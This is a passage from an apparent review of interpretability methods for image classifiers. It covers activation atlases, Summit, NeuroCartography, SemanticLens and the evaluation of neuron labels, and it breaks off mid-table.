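The reversal is a reason to doubt neuron-only comparisons of networks, including the earlier finding that nine networks were about equally interpretable. The new ranking is less certain than that general warning, because ResNet50 leads VGG16 by only 3.6 points, and the two scores come from different groups of people who judged different sets of units.

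### From one neuron's photographs to a whole layer

A semantic dictionary needs one set of directions that works for every photograph. Colin and colleagues instead learned a separate set of ten for each neuron, from 300 photographs chosen based on that neuron's responses. The photographs used to illustrate each direction also came only from the 2,500 that activated its partner neuron most and the 400 that activated it least. The result therefore shows that people find one part of a neuron's response clearer than the whole, but Colin and colleagues leave the question of how readable a layer's full dictionary would be for future work.

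Dey et al. (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, report that the principal components of whole layers in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, are significantly more interpretable than its neurons. This is compatible with PCA's poor results against NMF, since PCA can do better than neurons and still do worse than NMF.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the human participants with software that chose whichever new photograph looked more like one of the references. They applied it to an early layer of a ResNet50, where the software's choices best matched people's. Directions found by clustering the layer's activation vectors were easier to predict than its 256 neurons, including when the photographs were less extreme.

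They then repeated the analysis on a network with random weights and found that directions already beat neurons before any training. Clustering groups similar photographs together, and even an untrained network produces similar activations for photographs with similar colours. Some of the advantage of directions may therefore come from this grouping rather than from anything the network has learned. Training did make a difference, since object labels better predicted the trained network's responses, while colour best predicted the untrained network's. Colin and colleagues ran no such control, so it's unclear how much of their 4 to 9 points comes from what the network learned.

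Both of their networks are also convolutional, and neither is recent. They chose NMF over sparse autoencoders partly because an autoencoder can learn directions with negative entries, which these networks' activations can never match. They also considered NMF more stable. When Colin and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on each of six vision transformers, between 50% and 84% of the first autoencoder's directions had a reasonably close match in the second.

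### Automated scores for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders learn one set of directions for a whole layer, but most comparisons of these directions with neurons use automated scores, such as the monosemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025). This score measures how similar to each other the images that activate a neuron or direction are. In CLIP, the best neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best direction from one common type of autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 1.00. The researchers also showed 71 people pairs of image sets and asked which set was more focused on a single thing. The majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time, but only 56% of the time when the two sets' scores were within 0.1 of each other.

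In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues got a more confusing result in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* when they compared this score with another. For the second score, software divides each image into a 4 by 4 grid and captions every square. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images, writes an explanation of the direction, and uses it to predict the activations in ten other images, five of which activate the direction strongly. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

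On photographs of birds, directions in the final layer of DINOv2 scored 0.35 on this test and neurons scored 0.28. Directions also scored higher in three earlier layers, though the researchers had to discard most of the neurons there because both the real and the predicted activations were zero. Neurons, however, had higher monosemanticity scores in all four layers. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, the two scores were not clearly correlated. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single automated score is enough to establish that a direction is interpretable.

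Much of this disagreement may come from how they calculated the monosemanticity score:

MS = (1 / N(N−1)) × Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ

The sum covers all pairs of different images, aₙ is the activation on image n, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m. Dividing by the number of pairs penalises directions that rarely fire. A direction that fires fully on 1% of images, all practically identical, scores about 0.0001. A neuron that fires at half strength on every image scores 0.05 if the images have an average similarity of 0.2. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the autoencoders with fewer active directions scored lower for every network and dataset. Pach and colleagues print the same formula, but it couldn't produce a score of 1.00 on varied images, so their software presumably divided by the sum of the weights aₙaₘ instead of by the number of pairs.

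The captioning score has a different weakness, because a caption can leave out the detail that a direction responds to. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the score against people's predictions in a small study, in which 16 of the 21 participants gave usable answers. They studied two directions, one for branches and one for water, and predicted how strongly each square of ten new images would activate them. On average, they scored 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, while the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 images, the human and automated scores correlated at 0.62, but with so few images the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The study didn't show participants any neurons, so it can't establish whether people find an autoencoder's directions easier to understand than neurons.

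## Activation Atlas: a map of what a layer responds to

A semantic dictionary explains one photograph at a time, so finding out what else a layer can detect requires looking up more photographs. In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues introduced the activation atlas in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. It gives an overview by mapping how one layer of GoogLeNet responds to a million photographs.

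### Building the map

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run a million photographs from ImageNet's training set through the network. In each one, pick a position at random, away from the edges, and record the layer's activation vector there. This gives a million vectors of around 512 numbers each.
2. Use UMAP to place the vectors on a plane, so that similar vectors land close together.
3. Lay a square grid over the plane.
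4. Average the vectors in each cell.
5. Synthesise an image for each average with feature visualisation and show it in the cell. The cell can also be drawn larger if it contains more vectors.
6. Calculate every vector's attribution to each class, using activation times gradient as in the 2018 article. Average these over the cell, and label the cell with the class it supports most.

Step 5 needs a slightly unusual target. If v is the cell's average and h is the activation vector that the synthesised image produces, the obvious approach is to maximise the dot product h·v. But an image can score well on this by producing a very long h that points in rather the wrong direction. Carter and colleagues therefore maximise

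(h·v) × cosⁿθ

where θ is the angle between h and v, and n sets how much the angle matters. Suppose v has length 1. An image that produces a vector of length 10 at 60° to v has a dot product of 5, which beats an image that produces a vector of length 4 in exactly the right direction. With n = 1, the scores are 2.5 and 4, so the second image wins.

In the atlas of mixed4c, a middle layer, animal heads fill the top left. Below them are fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, then beaches and open water. Printed text, people and fruit appear in separate areas.

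The class labels often name things that aren't in the pictures. Cells that show only water support "starfish" and "sea lion", because water is evidence for anything that lives in it. Cells that show people support "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie", since ImageNet has very few classes for people but many for things they hold or wear. In early layers the labels are fairly arbitrary, because a texture on its own is weak evidence for any class.

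Atlases of different layers show how features combine. In mixed4c, sand and water have separate cells, and both support "sandbar". In mixed5b, the last of the main layers, a single cell shows sand and water together.

### Combinations instead of single neurons

A dictionary has one picture for each channel, while each picture in an atlas shows a direction that usually involves many channels. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet and these combinations to words. You can learn much more about what people can express in English from a list of common words than from the alphabet.

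In the earlier example of the puppy's ear, the dictionary had separate pictures for the channels that respond to a floppy ear, short fur and a snout. If those channels often fire together in similar proportions, an atlas will have a cell for the combination, and its picture will look something like the head of a short-haired dog.

There are too many possible combinations of channel activations to draw them all. Even if each of 512 channels could only be on or off, there would be 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations. An activation atlas uses real photographs to sample combinations that occur.

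This also helps with polysemantic neurons. The GoogLeNet channel that fires for both cat faces and car bodies has a confusing dictionary entry. In an atlas, the other channels can separate the two cases, because a cat's face produces much the same activations as other animal heads, and a car much the same as other vehicles.

The atlas doesn't show which channels make up a cell or which cells share channels. Its cells also don't add up to an activation vector the way the groups from matrix factorisation do. A viewer therefore can't use the atlas to work out what the layer would do with a combination that wasn't in the sample.

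### Turning a grey whale into a great white shark

To study a single class, the team mapped only the vectors that support it, using t-SNE, which gave better results here than UMAP. To compare two classes, they plotted the difference in attribution on the horizontal axis and placed similar vectors near each other vertically.

In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like white teeth in a pink mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. The team looked up the same feature in the atlas for mixed5b and found that it supported "baseball" more than any other class. This suggested that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale could make the network classify the photograph as "great white shark".

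When the team pasted a small baseball into the photograph, the network's top answer changed from "grey whale" to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the top answer changed to "baseball".

As an invented example, suppose the photograph starts with scores of 12 for whale, 10 for shark and 3 for baseball, and each increase in the ball's size adds 3 to the shark score and 6 to the baseball score. Shark leads after one increase, with 13 to whale's 12, and baseball leads after three, with 21 to shark's 19.

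Two other comparisons gave similar predictions. A feature that was stronger evidence for "scuba diver" than for "snorkel" supported "steam locomotive" most, apparently because the network used its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Noodles were stronger evidence for "wok" than for "frying pan", but adding them to a photograph of a frying pan had less effect. The noodles were closer to the middle of that map, so their attribution to the two classes differed less.

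Carter and colleagues then tested sets of ten patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the top answer to the intended class in about two photographs in five. This rose to about half when the team used the most effective patch size and whichever corner worked best. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check whether the patches worked merely by covering part of the whale.

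This is good evidence that the atlas can reveal surprising facts about a network's behaviour, because the team made a prediction from the map and then tested it by changing the input. A successful test of this kind is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of a picture.

The baseball result is weaker evidence about the mechanism. A baseball changes activations throughout the network, so the change in the answer doesn't show that one detector responds to both stitching and teeth. To test that, the team could have removed the suspected direction from the layer, as Hilton and colleagues did with the buzzsaw group in CoinRun, and checked whether the baseball still had the same effect. Noise is also a fairly weak control. Patches of unrelated objects, such as teapots, would have shown whether the effect required a baseball.

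The experiment doesn't show how often such predictions fail. The team chose the examples and tested only one network. They say that not every class comparison reveals a patch like this, and they think a systematic search would find patches more effectively. They claim that the atlas revealed these weaknesses before anyone knew to look for them.

### How the map can mislead

*On UMAP's True Loss Function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) shows that UMAP in effect aims to reproduce only which points are each other's nearest neighbours, so distance on an atlas is not a reliable measure of difference. If the dogs are twice as far from the fruit as from the cars, it doesn't follow that the network represents dogs as more similar to cars than to fruit. Reading distance this way is the most natural mistake to make with an atlas, and *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four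 Domains* (2025) reports that it is common among people who use such maps in their work.

Empty areas are just as hard to interpret. A gap between two clusters may reflect a real difference, but *DRtool* (2025) warns that methods of this kind often produce clusters when the data has none. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) give an example from genetics in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. On a map of people's genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. Similarly, a patch of half sand and half water could end up among the beaches, leaving a gap even though the layer responds to a smooth range of mixtures.

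Carter and colleagues describe a vague area of mammals in mixed4a that separates into distinct "peninsulas" in later layers, and they interpret this as the network refining its concepts. They may well be right, but UMAP tends to produce compact clusters anyway, so the shapes alone are weak evidence. Measuring how well the groups separate in the original 512 or so dimensions would be a better test.

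The t-SNE maps used for single classes have similar problems. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) also describes earlier evidence that t-SNE failed to show real clusters.

Researchers disagree about how much these faults matter. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes significant distortion. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that such maps of cells do make sense. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak and one of UMAP's creators, recommend using maps to find hypotheses, then testing them independently. The baseball experiment was such a test, but the interpretation of the peninsulas did not get one.

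Averaging the vectors in a cell introduces a separate error. Suppose half of a cell's vectors are (8, 0), from baseball stitching, and the other half are (0, 6), from sharks' teeth. Their average is (4, 3), so the cell's picture shows a mixture of stitching and teeth that no photograph produced. A picture that seems to show one feature with two uses could come from two separate features in the same cell. Averaging can also hide rare features, since a pattern found in 2% of a cell's vectors will barely affect the picture. The class labels are also based on averages, so if a feature raises a class's score by 2 in half of its contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average attribution is zero.

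A finer grid reduces this problem because each cell mixes fewer things together. With a million vectors, a 20 by 20 grid has an average of 2,500 vectors per cell, while a 100 by 100 grid has 100. But the finer grid also gives the viewer 10,000 pictures to look at, so some of the team's atlases show smaller cells as the viewer zooms in. The team also tried grouping the vectors with clustering algorithms, which guarantee that each average is close to real activations, but found the resulting pictures harder to interpret.

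An atlas also shows only what was in the sample. Suppose an object appears in one photograph in 10,000 and covers two of the layer's 196 positions. Among a million photographs, about 100 contain the object, but the randomly chosen positions land on it only about once. The team found that 100,000 vectors were often enough for an overview, but an overview is little help in finding rare features. Because the sample comes from ImageNet's training photographs, the atlas also can't show how the layer responds to very different inputs.

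An atlas's layout depends on UMAP's settings, and similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of different layers. Carter and colleagues say it is hard to learn anything from comparing the atlases of two slightly different models.

### Summit: a graph for each class

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) object in *SUMMIT* that an atlas leaves out the connections between layers. Their system, also for GoogLeNet, summarises each class as a graph whose nodes are channels and whose links show which channels feed which. It uses all 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs instead of a random sample of positions.

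For each photograph, the software finds every channel's highest activation. It then marks the strongest channels in each layer until they account for 3% of the layer's total. Counting the marks over all photographs of a class shows which channels the class activates most consistently.

The software finds the links by calculating how much each channel in one layer contributes to each channel in the next, and marks the five largest contributors. PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, then selects the channels that are both frequently active and well connected. Each channel in the finished graph has a feature visualisation, and pointing at it shows ten dataset examples.

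The team's main example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish. Its graph has many detectors for fingers, hands and people, but detectors for fish and scales don't appear until mixed4d. None of them detects a fish's eye, face or fins. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training photographs and found that most showed someone holding up a tench. They then checked the lionfish, whose venomous spines people avoid touching, and found no detectors for people in its graph.

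This is a plausible account of what the network learned, but the team didn't test it directly by editing out the hands and checking whether the network still recognised the fish. Channels for hands would be active in these photographs even if the network ignored them when deciding on "tench". The links don't show whether it used them, because they measure how strongly one channel feeds another, not how much either affects the answer.

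Ranking channels by activation also made five channels appear important for many classes, although they detected nothing relevant. One of them responded to the border of the image. The team noticed the problem, removed the five channels, and generated all the graphs again.

Hohman and colleagues report no user study, so there are no figures for how well people understand Summit's graphs. The published evidence consists of examples the team explored themselves. They also presented the system to researchers at companies and government laboratories and planned longer studies with them.

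### NeuroCartography: clusters and a map of channels

Another problem with long lists of channels is that many channels detect nearly the same thing. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by grouping GoogLeNet's channels in two stages.

The first stage compares the 200 photographs that activate each channel most. The similarity of two channels is the number of photographs on both lists divided by the number on either list. Comparing every pair of channels would be slow, so the software uses hashing, which puts similar channels in the same group with probability

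1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰

where s is the similarity. Two channels that share 36 of their 200 photographs have a similarity of 0.10 and an 86% chance of ending up together. With 10 shared photographs, the chance is only 3%.

This stage could group car detectors with road detectors, since cars and roads appear in the same photographs. The second stage therefore separates channels that fire in different parts of a photograph.

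The system also has a map of all the channels. Each dot on the map stands for one channel, whereas each picture in an activation atlas shows a combination of channels. The software learns a vector for each channel, moving two channels' vectors closer together if they share some of the photographs that activate them most, and moving random pairs apart. It then uses UMAP to place the vectors on a plane. A "dog face" channel should therefore end up near a "furry body" channel, even though they detect different things.

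On this map, the team noticed a few channels far from all the others, and dataset examples showed that these channels detected watermarks. Their separation makes sense because a watermark can appear on a photograph of anything, so the channels activate together whatever the subject. Distance on a UMAP plot is weak evidence of this by itself, but several of the channels also shared a cluster.

Park and colleagues tested the clusters on 244 crowd workers, who gave 3,374 judgements. Each question showed image patches for six channels. Usually five of the channels came from one cluster and the sixth was an intruder drawn at random from the rest of the network, but in some questions all six were chosen at random. Workers didn't know which kind of question they had. They selected the channels that belonged together, if any did, and described what those had in common.

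| Channels shown | Wrongly included | AUC | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster picked by hand | 6.1% | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Cluster from NeuroCartography | 11.8% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| All random | 30.6% | n/a | n/a |

The AUC is the probability that a larger share of workers included a genuine cluster member than included an intruder, so guessing would give 0.5. Descriptions of different sets had an average similarity of 0.30.

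Most people therefore found the automatic clusters clear, though workers included the intruder about twice as often as with hand-picked clusters. The 30.6% for random channels is a warning that people readily find patterns where there are none.

The task was probably easier than using the real system, because an intruder from anywhere in the network could be an edge detector among dog faces, which is easy to reject. An intruder from the same layer that fired for many of the same photographs would have better tested whether the boundaries between clusters make sense. The method also can't split a polysemantic channel, so it can't put a channel's response to cat faces in one cluster and its response to cars in another.

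The study tested only the clusters, not whether people read the map correctly or understand the network better after using it. De Bodt and colleagues note that user studies of flat maps are relatively rare. In *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning*, Lu and Perer (2022) put a map of neurons into a tool for radiologists, who can outline part of a mammogram to find the neurons that respond to it and then label those neurons. They say the system still needs extensive evaluation, including of whether it makes the model's decisions clearer to its users.

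## SemanticLens: searching neurons by text

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets users search a network's neurons by text. When a user types "watermark", SemanticLens lists the neurons whose strongest examples best match the word. Someone checking a network for problems can therefore look for watermark detectors directly, whereas the NeuroCartography team found GoogLeNet's because a few channels happened to lie far from the others on a map. Like an ordinary semantic dictionary, SemanticLens also shows what a chosen neuron responds to. In convolutional networks, the "neurons" it searches are whole channels. Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens* page links to a live demo.

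### Earlier ways of labelling neurons

A text search needs some link between neurons and words. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which got this link from human annotations. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each object, part, colour or texture. Software finds the pixels where a channel fires strongly and compares them with the pixels marked for each concept, using

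IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area

Suppose a channel fires strongly on 100 pixels, people marked 80 pixels as "wheel", and 60 pixels are in both areas. The two areas cover 120 pixels in total, so the score is 60/120, or 0.5. The channel's label is the concept with the highest score over the whole collection.

Network Dissection can find only concepts that people have annotated. Broden lacks many of the animal species that ImageNet classifiers learn to recognise, so a detector for one breed of dog can at best get the label "dog".

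*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the annotations with CLIP, a model that converts images and text into vectors in the same space, so that the vector for a photograph of a beach is close to the vector for the phrase "a beach". CLIP-Dissect scores every image in a collection against every phrase on a list, then labels a neuron with the phrase whose scores best match the neuron's activations on those images. The list can contain any phrase, and nobody has to mark any pixels. For neurons in the output layer, whose meanings are known, its labels were more accurate than those of earlier methods.

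Dreyer and colleagues point out that a neuron detecting noses and one detecting eyes will both fire on photographs of faces, so comparing their activation patterns does little to tell them apart. SemanticLens instead analyzes the part of each photograph that made the neuron fire.

### From a neuron to a search result

SemanticLens carries out the first three steps below once for each network, and the last two for each query:

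1. Find the 30 or so images in a dataset that activate the neuron most. On ImageNet, using more than 30 made little difference.
2. Crop each image to the part that made the neuron fire. An attribution method called Concept Relevance Propagation finds this part, and the crop leaves out areas with less than 1% of the highest attribution.
3. Convert the crops into vectors with Mobile-CLIP, a recent version of CLIP, and average them.
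4. Put the user's query into a few templates, such as "a watermark" and "an image of a close up of watermark", convert these into vectors and average them. The user can also search with an image.
5. Score every neuron against the query and show the highest scores first.

If Eₖ is the set of crops for neuron k and F(x) is the vector for crop x, the neuron's position in CLIP's space is

ϑₖ = (1/|Eₖ|) Σ F(x)

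and its score for a query with vector q is

score(k) = cos(q, ϑₖ) − cos(q₀, ϑₖ)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vector q₀ comes from the same templates with the concept left blank.

The table gives invented numbers for the query "watermark".

| Neuron's strongest examples | Similarity to "watermark" | Similarity to the empty prompt | Score |
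|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks on photographs | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Printing on packets | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Blurry, mixed close-ups | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Floppy ears | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.01 |

Without the subtraction, the blurry close-ups would rank second, because they are similar to almost any caption that mentions an image of a close-up. Subtracting the similarity to the empty prompt removes this advantage.

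Averaging the crops' vectors has a similar purpose. One watermark may lie across a beach and another across a bicycle, so the average keeps what the crops share and weakens the rest. This works less well for a polysemantic neuron. If half of its crops show cat faces, half show cars, and the two kinds have vectors at right angles, the average has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to either kind. With three such kinds, it would be 0.58. A neuron that reliably detects cats can therefore rank below one that detects only something roughly like a cat.

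### Searching a ResNet-50

Dreyer and colleagues searched for "person" in ResNet50v2, a version of ResNet-50 trained for longer. The examples for the two closest neurons show people wearing hijabs and people with dark skin, respectively. The network can have such neurons without treating anyone unfairly, but the second neuron also contributes to the classification "steel drum", which suggests that the network associates the instrument with the skin colour of the people playing it.

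A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to watermarks and other text laid over photographs. A search for "bioluminescence" found a neuron for glowing organisms, and a search for "Hamburg" found neurons that respond to ships and harbours. Searches for "animal snout", "dog snout" and "cat snout" gave different results. The team chose all these examples and judged the results by looking at the neurons' images.

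A search always returns a ranked list, even if no neuron matches the query, so the user has to check the scores as well as the order. When the system assigns labels automatically, it leaves a neuron unlabelled if its best score is below 0.025, which would exclude the last two neurons in the table.

The team found no neuron in ResNet50v2 for Angus or Hereford cattle, and suggested that more training data on these breeds could improve the network. But a failed search is weak evidence that a network lacks a concept. The network could recognise Herefords from a combination of neurons for red-brown fur, white faces and short horns, none of which would match "Hereford" well. The search could also have failed because Mobile-CLIP can't distinguish the breeds.

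### A map of the neurons

SemanticLens also uses UMAP to place the neurons of ResNet50v2's last hidden layer on a plane. The software groups them into 60 clusters and labels each cluster with the two phrases that fit it best. Animal clusters are on the left of the map and vehicle clusters are in the centre. Of the layer's 2,048 neurons, 146 have the label "dog", compared with 34 for "insect", 32 for "food" and 31 for "bird".

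SemanticLens places two neurons close together on its map if CLIP gives their examples similar vectors, whereas NeuroCartography places two channels close together if they fire on the same photographs. The SemanticLens map therefore shows how CLIP organises the neurons' meanings, and the network itself might use neighbouring neurons for different purposes. Using CLIP's vectors allows neurons from different networks to share one map. On a map of the original ResNet-50, an isolated cluster contains neurons that respond to Chinese text, which appears on some ImageNet photographs and is a known source of false associations.

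Comparing the two networks also revealed a neuron in the original ResNet-50 that responds to mop-like textures. The network uses it for both "mop" and "Komondor", a dog breed with a corded white coat. ResNet50v2 has a separate neuron for the Komondor.

### Checking what the network uses to recognise an ox

SemanticLens audits a network by checking whether its important neurons respond to concepts a person would expect it to use. For the ImageNet class "ox", the researchers listed valid concepts, such as "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and spurious ones, such as "palm tree" and "cart". The audit records each neuron's highest search score for any valid concept and its highest for any spurious one. Concept Relevance Propagation then estimates how much the neuron contributes to "ox".

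Several important neurons matched spurious concepts, including palm trees, carts and Indian people. This makes sense because many of ImageNet's photographs of oxen show farmers ploughing or animals pulling carts.

Text search alone couldn't have found all of these concepts, because someone has to think of "palm tree" before typing it. The team first tried a general list of labels, but some neurons that mattered for "ox" matched nothing on it. Those unmatched neurons were arguably the most useful result of the automatic labelling, because the team then looked at their examples by hand and found palm trees, Indian people and watermarks.

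The labels can also be uncertain. The January 2025 preprint gives the number 179 in the third block both to a neuron labelled "long fur" and to the unlabelled neuron for Indian people. This could be a misprint, or a single neuron could respond to both long fur and Indian people.

To test whether the spurious concepts affect the network's answers, the team used an image generator to make pictures that contained them but no ox. They compared the network's "ox" scores for these pictures with its scores for real photographs of oxen, using the AUC, which is the probability that a random ox photograph scores higher than a random generated picture. For pictures with just a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person, the AUC was above 0.98, so these pictures rarely scored higher than real ox photographs. For pictures that combined all three, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers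 for more than half of them.

That is a large effect, since the network chooses from 1,000 classes. But it shows only that the scene as a whole pushes the network toward predicting an ox. To show that the neurons found in the audit are responsible, the team would have to switch them off and check whether the effect disappears.

The team repeated the audit for 26 other classes. In every one, some of the important neurons responded to backgrounds or other spurious concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". Some spurious concepts are more alarming than others, since snow is reasonable evidence that a blurry object is a shovel but a person's skin colour is poor evidence for a steel drum.

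### Removing the wrong neurons from a skin-cancer detector

Dreyer and colleagues also examined a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. They used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions to search the network's neurons for signs that dermatologists look for, such as an irregular border. They found neurons for several of these signs. The network also had neurons for plasters and red skin, which contributed strongly to "not melanoma", and for rulers, which contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

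The team tried deleting 40 of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer and, separately, retraining the network on images with plasters, rulers and red tints added at random. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on images without these artefacts. But after the deletion, adding a red tint still reduced accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts.

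The search therefore found a real problem but not all the neurons involved, just as the "buzzsaw" group in CoinRun didn't include everything the agent used to detect buzzsaws. A list of matching neurons can show that a network has learned something, but deleting all of those neurons may not remove what it learned.

### Scoring how readable a neuron is

SemanticLens has three scores for how easily people can interpret a network's neurons. All three compare vectors in the space of CLIP or a similar model.

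Clarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of a neuron's crops. With n crops, whose vectors are v₁ to vₙ, it is

clarity = (1 / n(n−1)) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where the sum covers all pairs of different crops, counting each pair in both orders.

For polysemanticity, software divides the crops into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and calculates

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(s₁, s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sums.

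The second score is useful because clarity can be low for different reasons. The neuron with 15 identical cat faces and 15 identical cars has a clarity of 0.48, since 420 of the 870 ordered pairs match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0. Another neuron might have the same clarity with 30 varied pictures of furniture, if every pair had a similarity of 0.48. Its polysemanticity would be only about 0.07, compared with 1 for the neuron with cats and cars.

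Redundancy applies to a whole set of m neurons:

redundancy = (1/m) Σₖ max cos(ϑₖ, ϑⱼ)

The maximum is over all other neurons j, so redundancy is the average similarity between each neuron k and its closest match. A network with high redundancy may still need all of its neurons. For example, a detector for a zebra's stripes and one for a striped fish have similar examples, but the network needs both to tell the animals apart.

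The team compared the scores with the judgements of more than 218 crowd workers, in separate studies of clarity, polysemanticity and the similarity of two neurons. The correlations were all above 0.74. In another task, the automatic measures were often better than the workers at picking the odd one out of three concepts. Dreyer and colleagues warn that crowd workers often hurry, so this result doesn't show that the measures are better than a careful person.

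The studies support using the scores to estimate how coherent a set of examples looks, but not how well the examples represent the neuron. A neuron's clarity would be high if its 30 strongest examples were all clear pictures of Labradors, even if it also fired half as strongly for thousands of unrelated photographs.

This may be why the scores differ more between networks than people's accuracy did in Zimmermann and colleagues' study of nine networks. ResNets scored as clearer than vision transformers, and ResNet50v2 as clearer than the original ResNet-50.

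Researchers can use automatic scores to test changes to training, since running a user study for every variant would be slow. Penalising activations during training, so that fewer neurons fire at once, improved all three scores. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the neurons of a VGG-13 clearer but also more redundant.

### What the search misses

SemanticLens represents each neuron by its 30 strongest examples, roughly one in 43,000 of ImageNet's training photographs. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. Lower activations often came from very different inputs, which people couldn't reliably predict from the strongest ones. If a neuron fires most for Labradors but also moderately for wooden floors, a search for "wooden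 floor" will miss that neuron, even if floors affect the network's typical answers more.

A search can also fail because the second model doesn't represent the query well. Researchers took the best-fitting concept for each of 2,048 neurons in a ResNet-50 and measured how well SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, could detect it in photographs. Detection was almost perfect for 1,059 neurons (AUC of at least 0.99) but close to guessing for 217, or about one in ten (AUC below 0.6). Mobile-CLIP may have trouble with different concepts, but a user can't easily tell whether a failed search reflects a gap in the network or in the search model.

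Words lose visual detail too, as the 2018 article argued, though a user can partly avoid this by searching with an image.

Dreyer and colleagues compared SemanticLens's labels with those from CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, a method that chooses the label whose images a neuron best separates from all others. They generated 40 images for each possible label and measured how strongly each neuron responded to the images for its own label. A score of 1 meant that no other label's images activated the neuron more. They think cropping helps SemanticLens label small things such as a mug handle. On VGG networks with Broden's 1,344 labels, SemanticLens often scored below both other methods.

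This test doesn't penalise labels that are too narrow. If a neuron detects all dogs, generated images of Labradors may activate it as strongly as any other images do, so the label "Labrador" could get a top score.

### Judging labels on more than the strongest examples

In most earlier user studies of labels, people saw a neuron's strongest examples and judged whether the label fitted them. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of the neuron's examples that match the label. It doesn't check whether other images that match the label activate the neuron, so the label "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that detects Labradors.

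They therefore used the correlation between the neuron's activation on each image in a dataset and whether the labelled concept is present in that image. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, of which 400 show animals and 10 of those show Labradors. If a neuron's activation is 1 for the Labradors and 0 for everything else, the correlation is 1 for "Labrador" but only 0.12 for "animal".

Asking three crowd workers about each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would cost around $600 for one label of one neuron. In the final version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan, Kulkarni and Weng reduced this to $2.16 with two techniques.

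The first is importance sampling. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample might contain no Labradors. SigLIP estimates which photographs contain the concept, and the software uses this estimate and the neuron's activation to pick mostly photographs that would affect the correlation most. It then corrects for the uneven selection. If a photograph was 50 times more likely to appear than in a random sample, it counts for a fiftieth as much. This reduced the number of photographs needed by a factor of about 13.

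The second technique deals with workers' mistakes. In a trial with known answers, workers were wrong about 23% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one photograph in 1,000, that error rate gives about 230 false sightings for each real one. The software uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept is really there. Suppose that it appears in 5% of photographs and two out of three workers say they see it. A majority vote would count it as present, but the probability is only

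(0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23) / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) ≈ 0.15

If all three workers see it, the probability rises to 66%. The software can start from SigLIP's estimate for each photograph instead of using 5% for all of them. Together, the two techniques made the study about 40 times cheaper.

An automatic comparison, which used SigLIP instead of people, first narrowed the candidates to five methods. Network Dissection was not among them, because its labels had an average correlation of only 0.12 on a ResNet-50 and 0.03 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.19 and 0.18 for CLIP-Dissect. It may have done poorly on the transformer partly because it needs a map of where a neuron fires, which these neurons don't have.

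For the five remaining methods, crowd workers judged labels for 100 random neurons from a late layer of each network. Three workers looked at each of 180 photographs per label. The table gives the average correlations, first with SigLIP's estimates as the starting probabilities and then with the same starting probability for every photograph.

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP start | Transformer, SigLIP start | ResNet-50, equal start | Transformer, equal start |
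|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
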